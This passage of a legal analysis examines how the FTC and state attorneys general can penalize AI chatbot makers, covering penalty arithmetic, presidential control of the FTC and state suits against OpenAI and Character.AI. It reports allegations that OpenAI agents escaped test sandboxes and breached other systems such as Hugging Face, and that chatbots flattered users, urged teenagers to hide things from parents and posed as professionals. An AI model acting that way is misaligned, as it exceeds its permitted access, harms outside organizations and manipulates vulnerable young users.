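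- Intimate images. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms that mainly host users' content to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC can seek penalties from platforms that fail to do so, even nonprofits.
- Practices already ruled unlawful. The FTC can send companies notice of an earlier litigated decision. A company that knowingly repeats the practice can then face a penalty, even though it wasn't part of the original case.

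The last route is of limited use against AI companies for now, because the FTC has settled almost all of its AI cases and a consent order doesn't count as a litigated decision. The agency could rely on older decisions about unsupported advertising claims, but a chatbot maker would argue that those decisions concerned very different products.

The FTC must normally offer a penalty case to the Department of Justice first. If the department doesn't file the case within 45 days, the FTC can file it itself.

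### What the hypothetical company could owe

The maximum civil penalty has been $53,088 per violation since January 2025. The total depends mainly on what a court counts as one violation. Each day that a company continuously fails to obey an order is a separate violation, and a court may also count each instance of a repeated banned act.

For the hypothetical company, suppose the FTC obtains an order that bans the safety slogan, and the company later uses the slogan again for 180 days. The results vary enormously:

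| Situation | How a court might count | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the slogan, under Section 5 alone | No penalty available | $0 |
| First COPPA violation involving 1,000 children under 13 | One violation per child | $53,088,000 |
| Use of the slogan for 180 days after the order | One violation per day | $9,555,840 |
| Showing the slogan to 2 million teenagers after the order | One violation per teenager | About $106 billion |

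The COPPA figure assumes the company also knowingly collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The Take It Down Act probably wouldn't apply, because a private conversation with a chatbot isn't a forum for users' content. If the company also ran a public gallery of AI-generated pictures and ignored 40 valid removal requests, the maximum penalty under the Act would be about $2.1 million.

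No court would impose $106 billion on a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. Judges must consider how blameworthy the company was, its past conduct, its ability to pay and the penalty's effect on its business. In a 1981 case against Reader's Digest, a federal appeals court accepted that each of nearly 18 million mailings had violated an FTC order, but upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, about ten cents per mailing.

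Counting violations by day, by contrast, can make the penalty too small. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $53,088, the maximum for one day, about every three minutes. If the judge counts only days, even the maximum penalty may not deter such a company, and the FTC would have to rely on the other terms of the order. A penalty can still be very large when an agency has a stronger basis for counting violations or the company agrees to settle. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches of an earlier order.

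These figures apply to orders the FTC itself issued. If a federal judge had issued the order at the FTC's request, the FTC would usually ask that judge to hold the company in contempt. The judge could then require the company to compensate the people harmed by the breach.

### Who controls the FTC

Penalties matter only if the FTC chooses to bring a case. Congress tried to limit the president's influence over that choice. It gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

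President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of any of those faults. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the limit on removal was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld the same limit.

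Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies on the government's behalf. The majority classed all three as executive powers and concluded that the people who exercise them must answer to the president.

Roberts also argued that if the president controls the agency, voters know whom to blame for its decisions, "and whom to fire." If the FTC dropped a strong case against a chatbot maker, for example, voters could hold the president responsible instead of a few officials most people couldn't name. In his view, independent commissioners are still subject to politics because they become more dependent on Congress, which writes their laws and funds them.

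Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the FTC was already accountable because the president chose its chair, could influence its budget and could remove commissioners who neglected their duties. Its priorities had changed from one administration to the next. In her view, the limit on removal stopped a president from using the agency against political enemies or to do favors for allies. She also said companies and the public had relied on its decisions being based, at least in part, on law and expertise. Slaughter said the ruling lets presidents replace watchdogs with "lapdogs," according to FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

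The accountability argument works best for broad policy. It is less convincing for a single investigation, because most of the evidence is confidential, voters may never hear about the decision, and few people will choose a president over one settlement.

The ruling also weakens the rule on party balance. A president can now fire the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty, and only Republicans remained at the FTC after the 2025 firings, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. Commissioners in the minority usually can't block a case, but they can see the evidence and publish their objections, as Ferguson did in *Rytr* when he was in the minority. An AI company or its users may now have nobody inside the Commission to argue against the majority.

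The ruling's practical effect is harder to judge. Six months before the Court ruled, the FTC canceled the Rytr order in response to a White House instruction, though Trump had already fired the commission's Democratic members by then. The Justice Department, which gets the first chance to bring most penalty cases, was never independent of the president.

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic offers evidence both for and against favoritism by the FTC. Ferguson leads the agency and co-chairs the president's task force on AI, according to Curi. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the public focus on its executives appears to confirm this. But OpenAI received a demand for documents on the same day, and people at other companies also have to testify. These facts aren't enough to show favoritism, but under the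 old rules an outsider would have had more reason to assume that the agency chose its targets based on evidence.

Presidential control may matter most after a case is over. A 20-year order spans five presidential terms, and each president can now choose commissioners who will enforce it strictly, ignore it or reopen it. A company that dislikes its order may wait for an administration that will ignore or reopen it.

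Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority vote, before the FTC acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests that such rules could limit one-party control, but warns that they might slow the agency or stop it from acting.

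## What powers does a state attorney general have?

A state attorney general doesn't answer to the president, and can usually ask a court to fine a company the first time it deceives people. Most of the office's power over AI products comes from the state's consumer protection act. These acts look similar, but some have gaps that could let the hypothetical chatbot company avoid liability.

### Fifty versions of the same ban

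According to the treatise *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws*, most state consumer protection acts are either "Little FTC Acts", patterned on Section 5 of the FTC Act, or modeled on a uniform statute on deceptive trade practices.

Thirty states and the District of Columbia tell their courts to interpret the state act consistently with FTC and federal court decisions on Section 5, according to *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Sayyed and Jung, 2025). Courts in five of the other 20 have treated FTC case law as persuasive. Judges in the remaining 15 have more freedom to interpret "unfair" or "deceptive" differently.

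State consumer protection laws vary more in their exceptions than in their bans. *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), a survey for the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, found that seven states had no broad ban on unfair practices. In Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming, the attorney general had to prove that a business had acted knowingly or intentionally. Twenty-one states exempted insurance companies and 14 exempted utilities. Only about half the states let an agency write rules against new kinds of deception or unfairness. Several states have since amended their laws.

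Michigan's consumer protection act exempts conduct "specifically authorized" by regulators. In 1999 and 2007, the state's supreme court read those words so broadly that almost any licensed business was exempt. The court overruled both decisions 4–3 on July 31, 2026, in a case about Eli Lilly's insulin prices. Now a business is exempt only if a regulator has authorized the particular conduct, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2026). The Michigan Chamber warns in *Court ruling overturns decades of legal precedent for regulated businesses* (2026) that regulated businesses and licensed professionals face more legal exposure. A licensed clinic that misled patients about a therapy chatbot could no longer rely on its license alone for an exemption.

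Rhode Island's legislature narrowed a similar exemption. Under *R.I. Gen. Laws § 6-13.1-4*, a business sued by the attorney general must now show that an agency regulates it and that its conduct complied with the relevant law or rules to claim the exemption.

### What four states ban

California bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17200*). The word "unlawful" lets the attorney general treat a breach of many other laws as a breach of this one. District attorneys and some city and county lawyers can also sue, so a company can face a case even if the attorney general does not bring one.

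Texas has no general ban on unfair practices. Its *Business and Commerce Code* bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" and gives more than 30 examples. One is claiming that a product has qualities it lacks, which fits the slogan "safe for teenagers". Another is hiding known information to induce a purchase. If the hypothetical company had dropped the slogan and hidden its test results to win subscribers, Texas would have a clearer case than the FTC, because the FTC would have to argue about what the company's silence implied.

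Texas would struggle to win a case under the act if the company had sold the same chatbot but warned parents honestly. Consumers can sue under the act over "unconscionable" conduct, but the attorney general can sue only over deceptive practices.

New York's general ban on deceptive practices has also covered unfair and abusive practices since February 2026. Its test for unfairness is the same as the FTC Act's. A company acts abusively if, for example, it takes unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect their own interests, or of their reasonable reliance on the company to act for them, according to the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025). The law might protect a lonely teenager who trusts a chatbot as a friend, though the company could reply that the teenager was relying on a fictional character, not the company.

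The legislature narrowed New York's new law almost immediately. An amendment signed on March 27, 2026 kept the old requirement that the practice be aimed at consumers and removed injuries to businesses from the unfairness test. It also confirmed that only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive practices and that private plaintiffs can sue only over deception, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*.

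South Dakota's statute was much weaker when Carter reviewed it in 2018. It had no broad ban on unfairness, and its ban on deception required proof of knowledge and intent. The hypothetical company's staff tests would help prove what it knew. But a company that never tested its chatbot could say it knew of no danger, so a rule like this gives companies a reason not to test. The FTC avoids this problem by treating an untested safety claim as deceptive in itself.

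### Refunds, evidence and juries

Carter found that states set maximum civil penalties between $1,000 and $50,000, and that only Rhode Island had none for a first violation. Rhode Island later authorized penalties of up to $10,000, according to Shephard.

States can also obtain refunds more directly than the FTC has been able to since *AMG*. New York's attorney general can seek restitution of any money a company obtained through an unlawful practice. A Texas court can order a company to compensate identifiable people for actual losses that arose no more than two years before the suit. Texas families who paid for the hypothetical chatbot could therefore get their subscription fees back in the same case that produced the penalty.

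Compensation for the teenager's injuries is another matter, because the Texas act excludes most claims for bodily injury and mental anguish.

Like the FTC, Texas and New York can demand evidence before they sue. Usually, Texas must also contact the company at least seven days before filing, and New York must give it ten days to respond. Texas can skip the warning if the company might destroy records or if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. A company that stops the practice after the warning can still face an injunction.

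In Texas, a jury can decide the penalty, and the state can file in any county where the company has done business. The jurors may have teenagers who use the chatbot. That gives a company a strong reason to settle, but juries don't decide these cases everywhere. In California, for example, a judge decided the state's case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants without a jury.

### What the hypothetical company could owe in Texas

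Suppose the company had 200,000 teenage users in Texas and ran 40 different advertisements there, all with the safety slogan, over 180 days. The state can seek up to $10,000 per violation, but the penalty provision has no rule for counting violations.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each advertisement | 40 | $400,000 |
| Each day | 180 | $1.8 million |
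| Each teenage user | 200,000 | $2 billion |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1.8 million in about an hour and a half, so the state would argue strongly for counting users. The company would answer that many users never saw the slogan.

In its 2026 trial against Meta, New Mexico sought about $2 billion, based on the 208,000 teenagers who used Meta's platforms each month, according to Quartz. The jury found 37,500 violations on each of two claims, MLex reported, and imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in all. A juror told reporters that the jury's count of teenagers was a compromise, according to Newsday.

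The California judge in the Johnson & Johnson case instead reduced the penalty for each violation to $1,250, half the maximum. The judge found 275,195 violations of two statutes in the company's instructions and marketing, so the total was still nearly $344 million, as Presiding Justice McConnell (2022) recounted on appeal. The appeals court removed $42 million for sales pitches to doctors because the state lacked evidence about them, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

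A state might avoid that problem with a chatbot, because the company may have a written record of every conversation. Advertising records could also show which users had seen the slogan.

A penalty counted by the day can be very small. In *People ex rel. Flippo v. Silva* (2017), a California case about two dishonest mortgage applications, the trial court apparently imposed a penalty for each day the sales were pending, for a total of only $21,500.

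Awards also fall short of the ceiling because courts and juries have to consider more than the number of violations. In Texas, they must weigh how serious the violations were, any previous violations, how much is needed to deter future ones, the economic effect on the company and whether it knew the practice was illegal. If a Texas jury accepted the same share of users as the New Mexico jury did, about 18 percent, and then imposed the maximum for each, the hypothetical company would owe about $360 million, or 13 days' revenue.

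In Texas, a company that breaks an injunction faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, but no more than $50,000 in total. The state can return to court if the company breaks the injunction again.

### Federal laws that states can enforce

State attorneys general can't sue under Section 5, but Congress lets them enforce some narrower federal laws. These include COPPA, the CAN-SPAM Act on commercial email and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act.

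Under COPPA, an attorney general can sue in federal court when a company's violations threaten or harm the state's residents. The court can order the company to stop the violations and compensate the residents. The state normally has to notify the FTC first, and the FTC can join the case. If the FTC has already sued the company over the same violations, the state can't bring its own COPPA suit against it until the FTC's case ends.

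If the hypothetical chatbot also collected data from children under 13, even a state with a weak consumer protection act could enforce COPPA's detailed federal rules. To seek civil penalties, the state would normally have to rely on its own law.

### Newer privacy and AI laws

Privacy statutes give attorneys general more specific rules to enforce than a ban on unfair practices. The comprehensive privacy acts of Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island took effect on January 1, 2026. *R.I. Gen. Laws § 6-48.1-8* treats a violation of Rhode Island's act as a deceptive trade practice, so the attorney general can use the remedies in the state's older deceptive trade practices law.

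Texas's privacy act, in effect since July 2024, requires reasonable data security, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The state could use it against the hypothetical company for leaving the database unsecured, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. The company would first get 30 days to fix the problem. That may work for a misleading privacy notice, but the company couldn't retrieve a teenager's conversations that strangers had already copied.

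California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for preventing chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. The law doesn't specifically assign enforcement to the attorney general, but the attorney general could probably treat a violation as an "unlawful" business practice under the state's general ban on such practices.

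Texas's AI act, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on the same day. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure. It bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent of encouraging people to harm themselves. The hypothetical company knew about its chatbot's behavior but didn't want teenagers to come to harm, so this ban probably wouldn't apply. The older law on deception would be the better choice, even though its penalties are lower.

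Attorneys general more widely seem to have reached the same conclusion. They are using long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws to police AI, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). One priority is AI marketed as a replacement for doctors, lawyers or financial advisers, whose professions require a state license.

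### What limits attorneys general

A state can have a strong statute but too few people to enforce it. Carter recommended that states fund their consumer protection work adequately, and Szóka and colleagues say that attorneys general don't have the resources to police every business in their state. A case against an AI company may also require experts who can interpret test results and explain what a safer design would have cost. A small office may have no such experts, and it has to weigh the expense of hiring them against its ordinary cases about scams and home repairs.

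Some states hire private law firms and pay them a share of any money they recover. This lets a small office take on a large company without paying millions of dollars in advance. But it can also lead the lawyers to prefer money over changes to the product. A firm entitled to 20 percent of the recovery would earn $60 million from a $300 million settlement but nothing from an agreement to redesign a chatbot. In 2010, California's supreme court allowed these arrangements in litigation over lead paint, as long as government lawyers kept control of the case. That control matters most during settlement talks, when a company may offer more money to avoid changing its product.

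A company's location is a smaller obstacle if it openly sells to people in the state. New York's amended act covers companies based elsewhere that do business in New York, although the Constitution still limits when a state court can hear a case against an out-of-state company. The hypothetical company advertises and sells subscriptions nationwide, so it would have trouble arguing that it had no connection with Texas or New York.

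Collecting the money can be harder. In October 2026, Mississippi's supreme court cleared the way for Michigan to enforce a judgment against a drop-shipping company, which sells goods that a supplier sends directly to buyers, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Mississippi Supreme Court Rules for Michigan* (2026). Collecting from a foreign chatbot maker with no money in the United States could be much harder still.

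Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. These officials have good reason to respond to parents' complaints, because voters can remove them. But filing a lawsuit attracts far more attention than checking a company's compliance for the next ten years. Elections also give officials a reason to pursue a famous company instead of an obscure one that does more harm, or to go easy on a major local employer.

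### Should states follow the FTC?

Szóka and colleagues want states to stay close to FTC precedent. They argue that companies offering AI services nationwide need consistent rules, and that judges and the FTC have spent decades interpreting the broad wording of Section 5. They also want the FTC Act's principle of fair warning to bind the states, which would rule out penalties for novel AI practices. They point out that a lawsuit can push a company to settle or change its product even if the claim is weak.

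Under one proposal, Congress would let states enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act against AI companies in federal court, in place of their own consumer protection acts. A state would have to give the FTC 30 days' notice, and the FTC could then take over the case.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sees a need for more state power. In a statement quoted by Frankfurt Kurnit, she welcomed the state's new law "at a time when the federal government is abandoning working people". Her argument is political, but there is also a legal reason to doubt that FTC precedent would bring much consistency. The FTC's AI settlements give state courts few rulings to follow, and the agency can change its position quickly. A state that adopted the FTC's theory about Rytr in December 2024 would have differed from the agency a year later.

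The FTC's right to take over state cases is the weakest part of the proposal. The president now controls the FTC, so a company with friends in the White House might face no independent enforcer.

New York has a better compromise. It uses the federal definition of unfairness but lets the attorney general decide when to sue. This gives companies much of the consistency they want, and the state doesn't have to wait for the federal government to act. Texas partly addresses the concern about fair warning by requiring courts and juries to consider whether a company knew its conduct was illegal. Other states could use the same rule to keep penalties low for honest mistakes.

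## How far have state lawsuits against AI companies got?

By early December 2026, two states had binding settlements over AI used in medicine and lending. At least ten had sued OpenAI, but none had obtained a court order against it.

| State action | Stage in early December 2026 | Binding terms |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Pieces Technologies | Settled in 2024 | Disclosure duties for five years, no payment |
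| Massachusetts and Earnest Operations | Settled in 2025 | $2.5 million, tests for discrimination, reports to the state |
| Florida against OpenAI | Filed in June 2026, request for a temporary injunction pending | None |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Filed in October 2026 | None |
| California against OpenAI | Filed in November 2026 | None |
| Several states' investigation of Character.AI | Company bankrupt, sale awaiting court approval | None |

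### The two settlements

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals AI software that summarizes patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, meaning the software would make up something seriously wrong less than once in 100,000 times. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. Texas investigated and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate.

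Doctors may rely on such a figure when they decide how closely to check the software's work. If the hospitals produced a million summaries a year, the advertised rate would mean fewer than ten severe errors. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be 1,000 severe errors, and doctors who believed the advertisement would have little reason to check for them.

Pieces settled in September 2024 but denied breaking the law. For five years, when it advertises a measure of accuracy, it must either explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor and keep its claims in line with the auditor's findings. It must also warn customers about known harmful uses. Pieces paid Texas no money. The settlement makes it harder for Pieces to mislead a hospital, but the company can keep selling the same software.

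In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models to help decide applications. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test the models for discrimination. One factor in the scoring was the average default rate among people who had attended the applicant's school, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million, test its models for unfair results and report to the attorney general on its compliance.

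Both companies signed an assurance, a settlement that doesn't require a trial. If either company breaks its promises, the state can use the breach as initial proof of a new violation, which the company would then have to rebut. But no judge ruled on the states' allegations. Both states also had something they could measure, either an error rate or a pattern of loan decisions, which states suing over a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager don't have.

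### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, all under Florida law. Four fall under the state's consumer protection act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (harm to the public as a whole). All but the misrepresentation claim name Altman personally.

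Florida's simplest claim is deception. The state cites OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and alleges that the product can lead teenagers to self-harm and addiction. It also alleges that Altman pushed out an earlier model, GPT-4o, without enough safety review. No court has made findings on these allegations. Much of the evidence Florida cites comes from news stories, interviews and former employees' public statements, so the state will probably need OpenAI's internal records to prove what the company knew.

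Florida's lawyers rely on two tests to argue that OpenAI acted unfairly. Under the older test, which the state's supreme court described in 2003, a practice can be unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral or unethical. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's conduct meets the narrower federal test, which is sensible because a judge may hesitate to punish a company mainly for being immoral.

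Florida also alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state, that they can get an account by entering a false date of birth, and that OpenAI collects their data without a parent's consent. The state calls this an unfair practice because it violates COPPA. Because Florida sued under its own act, it did not have to notify the FTC or file in federal court, but it still has to show a violation of COPPA. OpenAI could answer that knowing some children lie about their age does not amount to knowing that a particular user is under 13.

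Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each willful violation, meaning one where OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court accepted the figure of 20,000 children under 13 and counted one violation for each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Florida values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so that penalty would be about 0.02 percent of the company's value. The state also wants damages and permanent changes to the company's practices.

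OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, four months before Florida sued. The withdrawal doesn't excuse any past violation, but Florida needs evidence about newer models to justify an order changing the current product.

### The injunction that Florida wants

On September 28, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction while the case continued. Attorney General James Uthmeier wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*. The order would also stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety, restrict ChatGPT's use of first-person language, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

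Uthmeier argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). As evidence, the state cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or entered other organizations' systems, including the breach of Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

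That last argument is weak because an executive can support rules for the whole industry without agreeing that a Florida judge should stop one company while its competitors carry on.

Some of Florida's requests go further than others. An order to stop calling ChatGPT safe would follow directly from the deception claim, and OpenAI could obey it within days. An order to stop developing models would affect work in California that Floridians never see. Florida's June list of requested orders included neither a development ban nor a ban on all minors. The hacking incidents may persuade a judge that OpenAI has trouble controlling its agents, but they are poor evidence that ChatGPT injures teenagers. Unless Florida specifies the "independent safety guardrails" it wants, a court could find an order requiring them too vague to enforce, as one did with the FTC's order against LabMD.

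Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as under deliberation.

### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general. The states want to try the cases before local juries, according to Zweifel-Keegan, and for now they draw on the same limited evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts.

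Zweifel-Keegan treats Arizona's five counts as a guide to the states' consumer protection theories. The first is ordinary deception. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app store ratings. This is probably the strongest count, since the state can compare each statement with the company's records.

The second count is deception by omission. Arizona says OpenAI hid its use of "dark patterns", design choices that manipulate people. Its examples are the chatbot's human-like manner and its habit of flattering and agreeing with users (sycophancy), which the state says made people dependent. OpenAI could reply that anyone can see that ChatGPT sounds human and friendly, but users can't see whether the company chose that tone to keep them coming back. Florida quotes OpenAI's 2025 admission that GPT-4o's responses had become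 "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission helps show what OpenAI knew, but because it was public, it is harder to argue that the problem was hidden after that date.

Arizona's third count, unfairness, alleges that OpenAI designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate age checks or testing. Arizona also said ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing information with their parents, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026). The hypothetical chatbot behaved similarly, and its maker had seen this in tests before launch. If Arizona finds similar test results at OpenAI, the count will become much stronger.

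The fourth count also alleges unfairness, over medical, legal and accounting advice that Arizona calls "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate". The state will have to address the benefits of this advice, because many people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a lease can't afford a professional, and some of them get a correct answer. Arizona would do better to focus on particular kinds of dangerous advice than to challenge all of it.

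Arizona also frames its fifth count as deception. It alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its sandboxes, the closed environments where it tests its systems, and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. Poor security isn't deceptive by itself, so Arizona has to prove the concealment. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and a court may doubt that the incidents would have mattered to someone choosing a tool for homework help.

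Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design. It also sues under its Children's and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, alleging that OpenAI collected minors' data for targeted advertising and other purposes that didn't fit the service. The state law covers some teenagers as well as younger children, so it could help the family of a fifteen-year-old, whom COPPA doesn't cover.

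Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models, according to Stan (2026) in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. The pause is hard to reconcile with the complaint, in Arizona and elsewhere, that OpenAI tested too little. A useful order would have to stop tests from which agents can escape but allow tests that find dangerous behavior before launch.

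Montana relies partly on its general privacy law, alleging that OpenAI took minors' data and precise locations without consent. The law also requires consent for design features that significantly increase or extend a minor's use, and a parent must give it if the minor is a child. A violation of this rule may be easier to prove than unfairness, because Montana wouldn't have to show that the extra use injured anyone or that the harm outweighed the benefits. Iowa emphasizes harm to older residents because that allows higher penalties.

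California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The public nuisance claim is risky because courts have traditionally used the theory for things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it thought the state had applied the theory too broadly. Other courts have been more willing to apply it to products.

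### OpenAI's public response

After Florida sued, OpenAI said it was "committed to getting this right" and that minors need significant protection, according to PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*. In October, the company told the Associated Press that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and older, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers has safeguards against self-harm, violence and sexual content and sends reminders to take a break. OpenAI said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

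OpenAI added that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures help show the product's benefits, but not how its heaviest users fare. If one teenager in 100 spent five hours a day with the chatbot and the other 99 averaged 12 minutes, the overall average would still be just under 15 minutes.

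Florida alleges that people can start using ChatGPT without an account, before they or their parents have seen any terms. If that is right, a parent may never get the chance to refuse, despite the rule on parental permission.

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Several states had been looking at Character.AI since the 2024 wrongful death suit, and Kentucky sued the company in January 2026. By then Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and it was settling with the families who had sued.

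The Illinois Attorney General says the multistate investigation identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, but it had not led to a judgment when the company announced its bankruptcy on October 12. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), the states allege, among other things, that the chatbots posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualized conduct, and encouraged children to use illegal drugs and hide content from their parents.

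Two days after the announcement, the 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the bankruptcy court. They asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale and reserved the right to oppose a sale or bankruptcy plan. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

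In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. According to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and the buyer will get user data, but not the accounts or data of people under 18. The court still has to approve the sale.

The exclusion of minors addresses one of the states' main concerns, but it can protect only the minors the company has identified. The company may still sell the conversations of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 22, along with those of adults. Adults' chats can be just as intimate, and the states have not won the protection they sought for them.

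A company in bankruptcy is still subject to consumer protection law. Bankruptcy pauses most private suits, but a state can usually continue a case to enforce its laws and can obtain an injunction. To collect money, however, the state has to wait with the other creditors. Suppose the $32 million is all there is, and legal costs and secured lenders take $12 million of it. If injured families and other ordinary creditors are owed $200 million, they share the remaining $20 million and get ten cents on the dollar. In a liquidation, the law generally ranks penalties behind those creditors' claims, so a state owed a $100 million penalty would get nothing.

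The buyer may also take the business free of many claims against the old company. An injunction against the seller might then protect nobody, because someone else would be running the chatbot. The states' best chance of a lasting remedy is to have the court's order approving the sale require the buyer to keep specific safeguards.

### Who wrote the chatbot's words?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a social network when a user posts a lie. The law has no exception for civil suits by attorneys general, so if it covered a chatbot's answers, it could defeat state claims based on those answers.

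To claim protection under Section 230, a chatbot company would have to argue that its answers come from other people, either those who wrote the model's training text or the user who wrote the prompt. That argument is weak because the user didn't write the answer, and the model normally composes new sentences instead of passing on someone else's. In a 2008 housing case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that the law wouldn't protect text an AI generates, but the Court didn't decide the point.

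The states can answer a Section 230 defense more easily on deception, because OpenAI wrote its own safety claims and Section 230 doesn't apply to them. No court has yet ruled on the defense in the states' suits against OpenAI. Character.AI didn't raise it in its first motion to dismiss the 2024 wrongful death suit.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead, arguing that people have a right to receive a chatbot's words, much as they have a right to read a novel or play a video game. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the suit go ahead. She allowed the company to invoke its users' rights but wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

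That ruling helps the states, but it came early in a private case, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. The same question has come up again in a suit over the shooting at Florida State University. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting has argued that OpenAI can't use free speech as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

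States can avoid much of the First Amendment problem by challenging how chatbots are designed. Megan Garcia (2025), the mother who brought the suit against Character.AI, told the Senate that the companies built chatbots to exploit teenagers' vulnerabilities and keep them online for as long as possible. A court could order age checks or a time limit without restricting which opinions appear in a chatbot's answers. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so the legal claims about slogans should survive.

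Florida's request about first-person language is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because a rule against saying "I" controls how the chatbot speaks. If the chatbot's output is speech, the state will need a strong justification for the rule. Requiring a clear notice that the user is talking to a machine would address much of the same concern and be less likely to fail in court.

### Proving the cause

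Companies also dispute that their chatbots caused the harm. In a private suit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, OpenAI said in November 2025 that his misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. In other cases, it could point to earlier illness or to a gunman's decision to shoot.

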